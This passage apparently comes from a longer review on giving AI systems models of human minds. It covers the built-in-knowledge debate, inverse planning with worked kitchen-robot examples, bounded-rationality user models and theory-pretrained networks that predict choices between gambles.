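Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind responded in a commentary, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They accepted much of the argument, agreeing that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models and that knowledge of other minds is among the most useful kinds of prior knowledge. They wanted agents to learn these models themselves, with as little hand-engineering as possible.

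Botvinick and colleagues' main reason was that building in knowledge by hand does not scale. Physics and theory of mind are unusual in having mature sciences that a designer can draw on. They doubted that anyone could do the same for human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even playing the video game Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears, points and lives.

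The dialogue example is the most damaging for anyone designing a machine partner. A theory of mind includes the assumption that a speaker has goals and beliefs, but not the knowledge that "it's cold in here" is often a request to shut the window, or that the same words from a plumber may be a diagnosis. There are far too many such facts to write down, and they differ between groups and change over time.

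Botvinick and colleagues also questioned the comparison of training data. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival network needed extensive practice before it could draw a new character from one example. But the idea of strokes in Bayesian Program Learning came from its designers' lifetime of reading and writing, so the program depended on their own "pretraining". This is a fair point about the total amount of experience, but it matters less to an engineer, who can reuse that human experience and may have no way to collect more data.

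DeepMind's researchers were also happy to build in some assumptions, though only very general ones, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. One of them, Neil Rabinowitz, later led the 2018 work, described earlier, in which a network learned its own prior about artificial agents.

In their response, Lake and colleagues said they recommended building in only a small core of ingredients, each with broad scientific support. They doubted that a generic network would ever acquire genuine intuitive psychology through gradient-based learning, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to the network's connections to reduce its errors. They thought it might take something closer to evolution, with a search over many network designs. They were also pleased that Botvinick and colleagues seemed to treat physics and psychology as possible exceptions to their rule.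 This is a generous reading, since the commentators wrote only that those two fields are suited to hand design. Still, the two groups did not disagree much about minds.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected even the small core in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods win in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build in human knowledge. Each time this helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on large-scale search and learning overtook it. Sutton concluded that designers should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. His list of things not to build in includes "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", which covers most of the infant knowledge that Lake and colleagues had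 in mind.

Sutton's examples do not count against all use of models. In chess, methods based on human knowledge of strategy lost to programs that search ahead. Those programs contain the exact rules of the game, and they usually assume that the opponent will choose the best reply, which is a very crude model of the opponent.

Sutton's argument also depends on computation being the scarce resource and on its supply growing. A Go program can generate as much experience as its computation allows by playing against itself. But more computation does not by itself produce more records of how a particular person works, or of how people react to a machine that no one has used before. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and this applies to someone designing an assistant for next year with a few hundred hours of recordings.

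### The three claims ten years later

The claim that intelligence needs models has held up well, partly because few people in this debate denied it. Richens and colleagues have since proved a precise version of it for agents that pursue long and varied goals. Their theorems do not require designers to supply the model.

The claim that designers must build the models in has held up much worse. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that a single kind of learning lies behind most of modern AI. A system repeatedly makes a prediction, measures its error and adjusts itself slightly. A language model predicts a missing word, and a game-playing program predicts how promising a position is. Associationists in psychology long held that the brain learns in roughly this way, by gradually strengthening and weakening links in response to experience. Their critics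 replied that this mechanism was too weak to produce structured thought, but Rothschild considers that reply no longer plausible.

He also separates how a system learns from how it then behaves. Slow, repetitive training can produce a model that works through a new problem step by step, which doesn't look like association. This removes much of the opposition between pattern recognition and model building, since training a system to recognise patterns may produce one that can build models. By late 2026 this was hard to dispute. Rothschild points to networks that beat people at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, and in the experiments on failing production systems described earlier, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in about half of cases.

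Rothschild takes the success of deep networks to show that a general learning mechanism can do far more than its critics thought, but not that people lack inborn expectations about number, space or agents. The networks are not blank slates, since much of their success comes from designs that constrain what they learn. He says that they still do not recover Newton's laws from watching objects that obey them.

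Language models are also an odd test of whether a machine can acquire psychology without being given any, because the people who wrote their training text already had a theory of mind. Pearl's point about causal knowledge in text is similar. A network that learns only from recorded steering and braking has no such text to learn from.

The claim that models save data has held up best, though later results are mixed. On handwritten characters, Lake and two colleagues reported in 2019 that networks had become much better at recognising a letter from one example, often on easier versions of the test. Networks had improved more slowly at drawing letters, splitting them into parts and inventing new ones. On Atari, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set in 2020, including Frostbite, but it needed far more play than DQN had. A year later, EfficientZero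 beat the human score on a typical game after only two hours of play. It learned its own model of each game and used it to plan, which supports the claim that models save data but is evidence against the claim that designers must supply them. On Frostbite, however, EfficientZero scored less than a tenth of the human total.

Rothschild agrees that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters. Tenenbaum, who wrote the 2016 paper with three colleagues, sees this gap as a sign that the field has taken the wrong route. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) points out that mice, with their tiny brains, learn to move and handle objects without language or a huge body of training data. He argues that brains are built from the start to model the world and choose actions, and that language later extends this ability.

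He also describes language models' abilities as jagged. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on a difficult contest for American high-school students but under 75% on one for children in the third and fourth grades. In a January 2025 study, models that could process images identified the colours of stacked blocks but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the stack would fall. For these older models, success on hard problems was a poor guide to success on easy ones, though the models of late 2026 may differ.

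Tenenbaum's own alternative relies less on language models. In one experiment, he and his colleagues described in words a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks, and asked people whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated each description into code for a simple physics simulation. Averaged over several runs, the simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier version that worked from pictures. The simulation needed no training on the task.

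In another experiment, participants read the results of team contests such as canoe races and judged how strong each athlete was or how hard they had tried. A language model suggested what mattered, for example that stronger athletes probably try harder, and then wrote a small probabilistic program that connected strength and effort to the results. Other participants invented complications, such as an athlete who had slept badly or had just had an energy drink, and the system extended its program to include them. Its judgments were much closer to people's than those of the language model alone.

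Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary, and success so far means agreeing with human judgments on small, tidy problems. Still, the approach has changed notably since 2016. He concedes that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the earlier models by hand, and that nobody does this for a human mind. In the newer system, a network that learned from text writes the psychological model, and the designers supply only the general machinery for reasoning with it. This partly answers the objection about dialogue, because no one has to write down in advance everything that might matter in a conversation. But the system also takes the language model's assumptions about people as its prior, and those assumptions may be wrong.

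## How does a psychological model infer what a person wants and believes?

Lake and colleagues wanted machines to explain people's actions by their goals and beliefs. The standard method is inverse planning, a kind of inverse model. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another, and roboticists have since adopted it.

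Planning means working out what to do to reach a goal. Inverse planning reasons backwards from a person's actions to the goals and beliefs that might explain them. The observer lists the goals and beliefs the person might have, computes how likely the person's actions would be under each, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule.

### Three steps towards the sink

Suppose a household robot watches a person in a kitchen with a sink at one end and a stove at the other. The robot considers two possible goals, reaching the sink (A) and reaching the stove (B), and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. A step towards the person's goal is worth 1 to them, and a step away is worth 0.

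If the robot assumed that people always take the best action, one step towards the sink would settle the matter, and one step back would then leave no goal that fitted. People do hesitate and wander, so most models assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual formula is

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the better one.

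If β = 1, a person who wants the sink steps towards it with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73. A person who wants the stove steps towards the sink with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule then combines these figures with the starting probabilities:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Three steps in a row towards the sink have a probability of 0.73³, or about 0.39, if the person wants the sink, and 0.27³, or about 0.02, if they want the stove. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants the sink is now 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.02), or about 0.95.

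If β = 0.2, the chance of a step towards the sink is 0.55 under goal A and 0.45 under the other goal, so each step is only weak evidence about the goal. The same three steps raise the probability of A to only 0.65, and the robot would need to see 15 such steps in a row to raise it to 0.95. The conclusion therefore depends as much on how rational the person is assumed to be as on what they do.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the robot had initially given the sink a probability of only 0.1, three steps would raise it to 0.69 with β = 1 and to 0.17 with β = 0.2.

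Designers can try to estimate β from data, but the formula contains only the product of β and value. Someone with β = 0.2 who values each step at 5 behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 who values it at 1. So designers can't tell from choices alone whether a person is careless or doesn't much mind where they end up. They also have to assume something about how much the goal is worth to that person.

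### Adding beliefs

The kitchen robot assumes that the person knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves an office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The student can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. They walk past the Korean truck and around the building, find a Lebanese truck, and go back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find a Mexican truck, although none was on campus that day.

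An observer that infers only goals can't reach this conclusion, because the student never walks to a Mexican truck. Baker and colleagues' model considers combinations of desires and initial beliefs. Desires are a value for each kind of food, minus a small cost for every step. Beliefs are probabilities for what is parked in the far spot. For a single action, the calculation is

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

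Here the percept is what the student can see from where they stand. The terms, from right to left, are what the observer assumed beforehand, what the student would see, how that would change the student's beliefs, and what the student would then do, with some randomness. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese best would have stayed at the second. A student who was sure the far spot was empty would not have gone to look. The whole path makes sense if the student was hoping to find Mexican food there.

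In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of 73 such paths and rated what the figure wanted and had believed. In the second, 176 people saw a figure searching for its favourite food cart. They knew the order of its preferences but could not see the carts, and had to work out from its path which cart stood where. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements.

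| Model of the figure | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No mind, only movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that left out mental states used statistical links between the figure's movements and people's ratings. It matched people's judgements of beliefs as well as the full model did, which is some support for the idea that people rely on surface cues. But Baker and colleagues had to refit it for each experiment, using 48 weights in the second, where it still did much worse than the full model. The hidden carts also show a practical use for the method, since a machine could learn about things it can't see by watching someone who can.

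The high correlation for desires slightly overstates how well the model infers them. The paths fell into seven broad types, such as going round the building and coming back, and the model's success came almost entirely from telling these types apart. Baker and colleagues also left out five paths that made no sense for a rational agent, so they did not test the model where its main assumption fails.

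More importantly, the model agreed with human observers' judgements about a student who did not exist, so nobody could check whether those judgements were right. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when they walk to lunch, but that observers may wrongly expect them to plan as well in other settings. A machine that reproduces human judgements can anticipate how people will interpret its movements, but it may still be wrong about what its human partner wants.

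### Limits in place of noise

Noisy rationality treats every mistake as random, but many mistakes have causes that an assistant could address. Computational rationality is the view that people behave approximately as well as their limits of memory, perception and computation allow. Ho and Griffiths describe a closely related idea, resource rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires. A resource-rational person uses the best method of deciding but may not reach the best decision, because further thought would take more effort than it was worth.

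People choosing between three snacks spend longer looking at the ones they like more. Ho and Griffiths describe a model in which each moment of looking gives the person a noisy estimate of how much they would enjoy a snack. It makes sense to look longer at the better snacks because the choice will probably be between them. The model produces this habit by finding the best way to use limited attention, so nobody had to add it by hand. Designers can derive predictions for a new task in the same way, which they can't do with a list of known biases.

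Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, fitted a model of this kind to data from 21 people searching for items in computer menus. The model specifies limits such as how long each glance lasts, and reinforcement learning finds the best way to search a menu within those limits. The researchers then looked for the glance duration that best reproduced people's search times. The fitted model predicted an average of 0.93 seconds per search, compared with the 0.92 seconds people took. With a glance duration taken from earlier research, the model predicted 1.49 seconds.

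The model's average was accurate, but when the item was not in the menu, it predicted that people would take several times as long to give up as they did. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues suspected that people remembered the menus because they had used them repeatedly. They added to the model a chance of recalling the whole menu at the first glance and a delay for making the click. The predicted time for missing items fell from 1.5 seconds to 0.57, close to the 0.49 that people took. Because the model's parts represented features of the user, the researchers could use its error as a clue to what was missing.

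### How far ahead does a person plan?

Under noisy rationality, the chance of an action depends on how good the action is, but not on how hard it is to work out that it is good. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. When the route is harder to find, but not longer, it settles for the blue star. An observer who ignores the difficulty of the search might wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences have changed.

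Jacob and colleagues give each person an inference budget, which is the number of steps for which they run a planning procedure before they act. The observer doesn't know the budget, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(action) = Σ_b P(b) × P(action | rewards, b)

Here b is the budget. The observer looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that together make the recorded actions most likely.

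In simulated mazes, this model predicted 44% of the next moves correctly, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. But the agents in those mazes planned in the same limited way that the model assumes. With data from people, the differences were small. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. When Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets by players' skill, the model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for noisy rationality. When they fitted budgets by the difficulty of the round, the model did slightly worse than noisy rationality, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of moves correctly, against 43.8% for an existing method that adjusts a different part of the search.

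The inferred budgets were more interesting than the predictions. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In the colour game, the weakest pairs of players fitted a model of a speaker who simply names the colour. Stronger pairs were mixed, and some of their speakers seemed to consider what the listener might confuse. Such a speaker may call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purple. The fitted noise levels in that game showed no pattern as clear as this.

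Knowing whether a person has overlooked a better route or dislikes it could help an assistant, even if this barely improves the forecast of the person's next move. The person needs a hint at the start of the journey only if they have overlooked the route.

### What has the person forgotten?

Someone who looks for their phone in three unlikely places may be searching sensibly, given a faulty memory of where they left it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act well given beliefs that forgetting has distorted.

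Zhu and colleagues ran their test in a T-shaped maze. A simulated user starts in a hallway, can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, and must then walk to whichever arm of the T holds the same object. At every step, each sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from the user's memory. The user forms its beliefs from the sightings that remain. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for 11 values of θ, from 0 to 1.

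The results look like familiar human habits. With a perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the right arm. At θ = 0.4 it looks several times before leaving, and at θ = 0.7 it sets off, forgets and goes back to check. With no memory, it guesses without looking. A noisy-rationality model could also produce detours, but they would occur at random, and the model would not predict a return to the room just before the turn.

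The inverse problem is to estimate θ from the user's movements. The observer keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, a set of memories the user might have at that moment. After every move, it gives more weight to the candidates that made the move likely. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. During this process, θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 were sometimes hard to distinguish because users with either value often act the same way.

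Every user in these experiments was a program that forgot in the way the observer assumed, and the observer knew how the maze worked. The experiments show that an observer can infer a memory limit of a known form from behaviour within a reasonable time. They provide no evidence that people forget like this, and Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

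### Predicting from remembered cases

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, object that utility-maximising models tend not to match what people do. They propose instance-based learning instead, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar past cases and how those turned out. An observer can use the same process to predict what someone else will do, without working out a plan for every goal the person might have.

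Each memory, or instance, records a situation, an action and its outcome. Its activation is higher if the observer has met it often and recently:

activation = ln Σ (time since each occurrence)^(−d) + noise

With the standard value of d = 0.5, an occurrence four time steps ago contributes half as much to the sum as one from the previous step. The observer is more likely to retrieve memories with higher activation. It values an option by averaging the outcomes in memory, each weighted by its chance of retrieval, and predicts the option with the highest value.

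Nguyen and Gonzalez tested this observer on programs that moved around a grid to reach one of four coloured objects. After watching a program, the observer had to predict its first step and its chosen object in a new grid. It predicted the object correctly 60% of the time in simple grids and 35% of the time in complex ones, where a less valuable object was much closer than the best one. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The test was also given to 198 people, whose accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's at any level of difficulty. Nguyen and Gonzalez used standard values for the observer's memory settings rather than fitting them to these people.

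This is weaker support than it may seem. The model needed 500 episodes to reach the accuracy that people reached with 20. Two observers can also be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Baker and colleagues' comparison was more demanding in this respect, because it checked the pattern of judgements across individual scenes.

The two approaches probably suit different situations. Remembered cases should work well for a partner's routines, which Gershman and colleagues say inverse planning tends to misread. But an observer relying on remembered cases would struggle with the student at the food trucks, whose favourite truck never appears.

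### People who adapt to the machine

Unlike the student at the food trucks, a person who works with an AI system knows they are being watched, and may act partly to influence what the system learns. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts models of users into four levels by how much of this they allow for. The examples in the table are of a music app.

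| Level | What the system assumes about the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaves in a fixed way that designers specify in advance | Every user skips a song after hearing it three times in a day |
| 2 | Has tastes that the system can learn, but only reacts to what it offers | A skipped song is a disliked song |
| 3 | Plans ahead, but treats the system as something that doesn't change | The user skips a song to reach a better one further down the list |
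| 4 | Plans ahead and expects the system to learn from what they do | A parent skips a nursery rhyme they enjoy so that the app won't play only nursery rhymes |

A level 2 app would conclude that the parent dislikes the song. Most existing user models are at the first two levels, according to Çelikok and colleagues. Inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues use it, is at level 3. Çelikok and colleagues don't recommend level 4 for every application, but they expect levels 3 and 4 to be important in the next generation of systems that collaborate with people.

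The study tested the idea with a version of Twenty Questions. A participant chose a target word, and the AI asked whether other words were relevant to it. The participant answered yes or no, and was told to help the AI find the target as fast as possible. One version of the AI had a passive user model, in which each answer depends only on how relevant the current word is. The other had an active user model, in which the user anticipates the AI's next question and chooses answers to steer it.

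With these versions, the AI can interpret the same answer differently. Suppose the target is "harbour" and the AI asks about "holiday". A participant might say yes to move the questions towards the seaside. With the passive model, the AI would take the answer as a sincere report that holidays and the target are closely related. With the active model, it would allow that the participant might be trying to guide its questions.

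Ten participants played with both versions for 20 target words each. They did better with the active version, which assumed they were planning their answers, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. Most of the work on limited planning and memory lacks such direct evidence from people. But the sample was small, and the instruction to help the AI encouraged the kind of steering that the active version assumes. Users who answer without much thought might do better with the passive version.

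People's efforts to be understood can also make inference easier. Ho and Griffiths give the example of teaching someone the even numbers. The sequence 2, 2, 2 is technically correct, but a helpful teacher would choose 2, 4, 6. A learner who knows the teacher is trying to help can therefore conclude more from 2, 4, 6 than from the same numbers drawn at random. Similarly, a robot can learn more from a demonstration if it knows the person is showing it something rather than just doing the task.

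### From an inferred goal to a helpful action

An assistant has to act before it is certain what the person wants. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, given the probabilities of the possible goals.

Suppose the kitchen robot can switch off the stove. Switching it off is worth 1 if the person has finished cooking and is going to the sink, but −4 if they are going to the stove, because it spoils the meal. Doing nothing is worth 0. After the person takes three steps towards the sink, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives the sink a probability of 0.95. The expected value of switching off the stove is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, so the robot does it. A robot that assumes β = 0.2 gives the sink a probability of only 0.65. The expected value is then 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.75, so the robot waits. The two robots act differently only because they assume different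 values of β, since they saw the same steps and assign the same values to the outcomes.

The same rule applies to a person's limits. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave their forgetful user an assistant that knew where the goal was but not how bad the user's memory was. The assistant could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or tell the user where to go for a larger one. It learned not to intervene when users had good memories. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and directions, often reminding them just before the turn. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied on directions, since the user would probably forget a reminder at once.

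Sometimes the assistant also has to predict whether the person will accept its help. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) describe a person who asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The direct route passes a doughnut shop. The person plans to resist the doughnuts, but will take over the car when the shop is close and regret it later.

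Their model explains this by how people discount delayed rewards. It divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + γt, where γ measures impatience. Suppose γ is 1, the vegan meal is worth 10 and the doughnut is worth 5. When the doughnut is five steps away and the meal is eight, the doughnut is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the meal 10/9, or 1.11. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal, still three steps away, is worth 10/4, or 2.5. The person now prefers the doughnut, although only the distances have changed.

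A car that predicts this can take a detour that avoids the shop but is two steps longer. The person can overrule the car at any point, but this takes effort, so they will accept the detour if the extra steps bother them less than taking over would. In simulations, the AI inferred people's biases and could nudge them towards better decisions, as long as their reasons for overruling it were not too strong.

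A model without this bias would treat the stop as evidence that the person likes doughnuts best, and a car that used it would drive straight to the shop. Both explanations fit the stop. The evidence for taking the detour is what the person asked for at the start and their later regret, so an assistant that sees only the driving has little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

### What the computation costs

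The kitchen robot compares two goals with a few multiplications, but richer settings involve many more hypotheses. Ten goals, ten initial beliefs and 11 memory limits make 1,100 combinations, and the observer has to work out how a person would plan under each one. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) calls this the key problem of the Bayesian approach. It says the reasoning becomes "prohibitively expensive for complex models" and that researchers end up with systems tuned to very specific situations.

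Planning under uncertainty is hard even for a single hypothesis. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan is intractable in general when a person can see only part of their surroundings, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states. They also suggest that an observer could reduce the computation needed to infer beliefs and desires together by guessing the beliefs, inferring the desires from the whole path, and then using those desires to revise the beliefs.

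Memory makes inference even harder, because the observer has to consider every way the person might have forgotten something. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the number of operations needed for exact inference grows in proportion to Sᵗ × t!, where S is the number of possible states and t is the number of steps. With ten states, that is 12 million operations after five steps and about 36 quadrillion after ten. For their approximate method, the number grows in proportion to the product of the number of candidate limits, the number of imagined memories for each limit, t and S. With 11 limits and 100 memories each, ten steps would take about 110,000 operations.

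Jacob and colleagues save computation by using planning procedures that a person could stop at any time and still have an answer. Each stage builds on the one before, so an observer that runs the procedure for 100 steps also gets the predictions for budgets of 1 to 99 steps along the way. Testing every budget therefore takes no more computation than testing the largest.

Designers can also do most of the computation in advance. For the menu model, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues needed 20 million training episodes to find the best search strategy for a single setting of the limits. Each simulation took hours, and an experiment took about a day on a cluster of computers. Zhu and colleagues likewise trained their 11 users beforehand, so their observer only had to look up how each would act. Faster computers will reduce these times, but designers will still need to know beforehand which tasks and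 limits will matter.

The list of goals raises the same difficulty. If the person in the kitchen is looking for their phone, a robot whose list contains only the sink and the stove will divide all its probability between those two. Its designers could add a catch-all goal under which every step is equally likely, or use a language model to suggest goals that fit the scene. A catch-all would keep the robot from assigning too much probability to the stove, but the robot still couldn't infer that the person wants their phone.

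## How much data does psychological theory save when predicting choices?

Researchers who predict choices between gambles don't have to list a person's possible goals in advance, because they can safely assume that people want more money. The prizes and usually the probabilities are on the screen, so researchers only have to predict how people weigh the options. Psychologists and economists have worked on this for decades, and some of their theories are good enough to serve as priors. Researchers also now have large sets of recorded choices for training a black-box model without those theories. They have therefore been able to measure the value of a psychological prior more directly here than in almost any other task.

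### Prospect theory and BEAST

Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, although on average it costs them nothing. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky explained this and other departures from expected utility with prospect theory, which gives a gamble the value

V = Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an outcome and pᵢ is its probability. The function v treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now, and gives losses more weight than gains. The function π replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for rare events. If someone counts losses double and treats an even chance as even, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50 to them, so they refuse it.

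A later model, BEAST (short for "best estimate and sampling tools"), has no such weights. It assumes that people estimate each gamble's expected value and also imagine how the gambles might turn out, often in a biased way. A person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

The first bracket is the difference in estimated expected value, the second is the difference in the outcomes the person imagines, and e is random noise. The imagined outcomes reflect four tendencies: expecting the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring mainly about whether the result is a gain or a loss, and avoiding the gamble that is more likely to bring immediate regret.

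Suppose A pays 3 for certain, and B pays 4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. B has the higher expected value, 3.2, but A has the better worst case, guarantees a gain, and has the higher average if all outcomes are treated as equally likely (3 against 2). Besides expected value, only the wish to avoid regret favours B, because B pays more four times out of five. BEAST therefore predicts that people will choose A more often than the expected values alone would suggest.

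### Training a network on a theory's predictions

The organisers of the 2015 choice competition gave entrants 90 problems like this one. For each problem, participants chose between the same two gambles 25 times, in five blocks, and after the first block they saw what both gambles had paid. Entrants predicted the share of choices that went to each gamble in new problems. The organisers scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares.

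Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, found a simple way to give a neural network the knowledge in a theory. They generated about 100,000 new problems of the same kind and used BEAST to predict how people would choose in each. Because this required no participants, they could make as many examples as they liked. They trained a network on these synthetic choices until it closely imitated BEAST, then fine-tuned it on the human data with very small adjustments so that it would keep most of what it had learned from the theory.

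The table gives errors on the 2015 competition's test problems. The last column is the square root of the error, which is roughly how far a typical prediction was from the actual choice rate.

| Model | Mean squared error × 100 | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw data | 7.39 | 27 |
| Best other standard method, raw data | 5.52 | 23 |
| Neural network, with features taken from BEAST | 1.81 | 13 |
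| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 10 |
| Competition winner, a variant of BEAST | 0.88 | 9 |
| Combined methods, with BEAST's predictions as an input | 0.70 | 8 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 7 |

With human data on only 90 problems, the prior cut the network's error by a factor of 14. The network also nearly halved the error of BEAST, the theory it had started from, so the data were enough to correct many of BEAST's mistakes, though far too few to learn to predict choices without it. Giving a network measures of BEAST's separate tendencies helped much less than giving it BEAST's predictions. That network still had to learn from the 90 problems how people combine the tendencies, and it did worse than BEAST alone.

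Botvinick and colleagues' objection to the comparison of training data applies here too. BEAST's designers drew on decades of experiments with gambles, so the pretrained network benefited from far more data on human behaviour than those 90 problems provided.

### When does the advantage run out?

Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, to see how long the prior would remain useful. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They trained two networks on increasing amounts of this data, one from scratch and one starting from the BEAST prior, and tested both on problems they had held back.

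| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in error × 100 due to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.002 |

With the least data, the error was 1.6 with the prior and 3.9 without it. With all the data, the error was 0.945 with the prior and 0.947 without it. The bias-variance trade-off predicts this pattern for a prior that is roughly right.

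Comparing the pretrained network with a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, gives one estimate of the saving. The pretrained network had an error of 1.38 after training on 4% of the data, or about 400 problems, while the random forest had an error of 1.41 after training on all of it. By this estimate, the theory saved about 10,000 problems' worth of data. That overstates the saving, because a network without the theory can also beat the random forest if it has enough data.

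The errors may also have converged because little predictable variation remained. About 16 people answered each problem, so the recorded shares are uncertain. If 70% of all workers would choose a gamble, the share in a group of 16 would typically differ from that by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on how consistent each person was over five trials. An error of 0.945 corresponds to about 10 points, so even a perfect model might not have done much better.

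With this much data, researchers can also test the theories themselves. In expected utility theory, a gamble's value is Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ, but the function u is left open, and economists usually choose a simple curve for it. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used a neural network and almost 10,000 problems to search for the best possible u. They turned values into choice probabilities with the same kind of formula as noisy rationality. If even the best u predicts worse than a less restricted model, the theory is misspecified.

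Peterson and colleagues started with a model in which people add up outcomes weighted by their probabilities, then relaxed its restrictions step by step until a network could combine all the information about both gambles in any way. This unconstrained network predicted choices best and beat every theory that researchers had proposed.

However, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) explain in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that a modified prospect theory did as well as the unconstrained network. The modified theory lets people's aversion to losses and their treatment of probabilities depend on the context. They add that a theory whose assumptions match what the network has learned should reach the same accuracy with less data.

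Turning an accurate network into such a theory may be hard even for a computer. Suppose people buy a car if it has enough of the features they care about, such as an electric motor, white paint and a low price. An algorithm can quickly find numerical weights that reproduce their purchases. But an engineer who wants to know what customers care about needs the plain list of features that matter, not just a good forecast of the next purchase. Reichman and colleagues point out that finding this list is NP-hard, so probably no method can always find it in a reasonable time when there are many features.

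### Whose choices did the network learn?

If a network learned from choices13k how people choose in general, it should also predict the choices in the smaller laboratory datasets. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) checked this by training models on one dataset and testing them on another. The table gives mean squared errors × 100.

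| Model | Tested on the 2015 laboratory data | Tested on choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network with BEAST prior, fine-tuned on laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added decision noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network trained on choices13k, no prior | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network with BEAST prior, fine-tuned on choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |

Each network did well on the kind of data it was trained on and badly on the other. A network trained on thousands of online problems predicted laboratory choices about half as well as BEAST, which was not trained on any of those problems. But the psychological models also transferred badly. BEAST's error more than doubled when it was applied to the online workers' choices. When trained on all of choices13k, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 1.00, compared with 1.30 without that prior. The prior helped more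 here than in the earlier comparison, so its advantage may depend partly on how well researchers tune the network.

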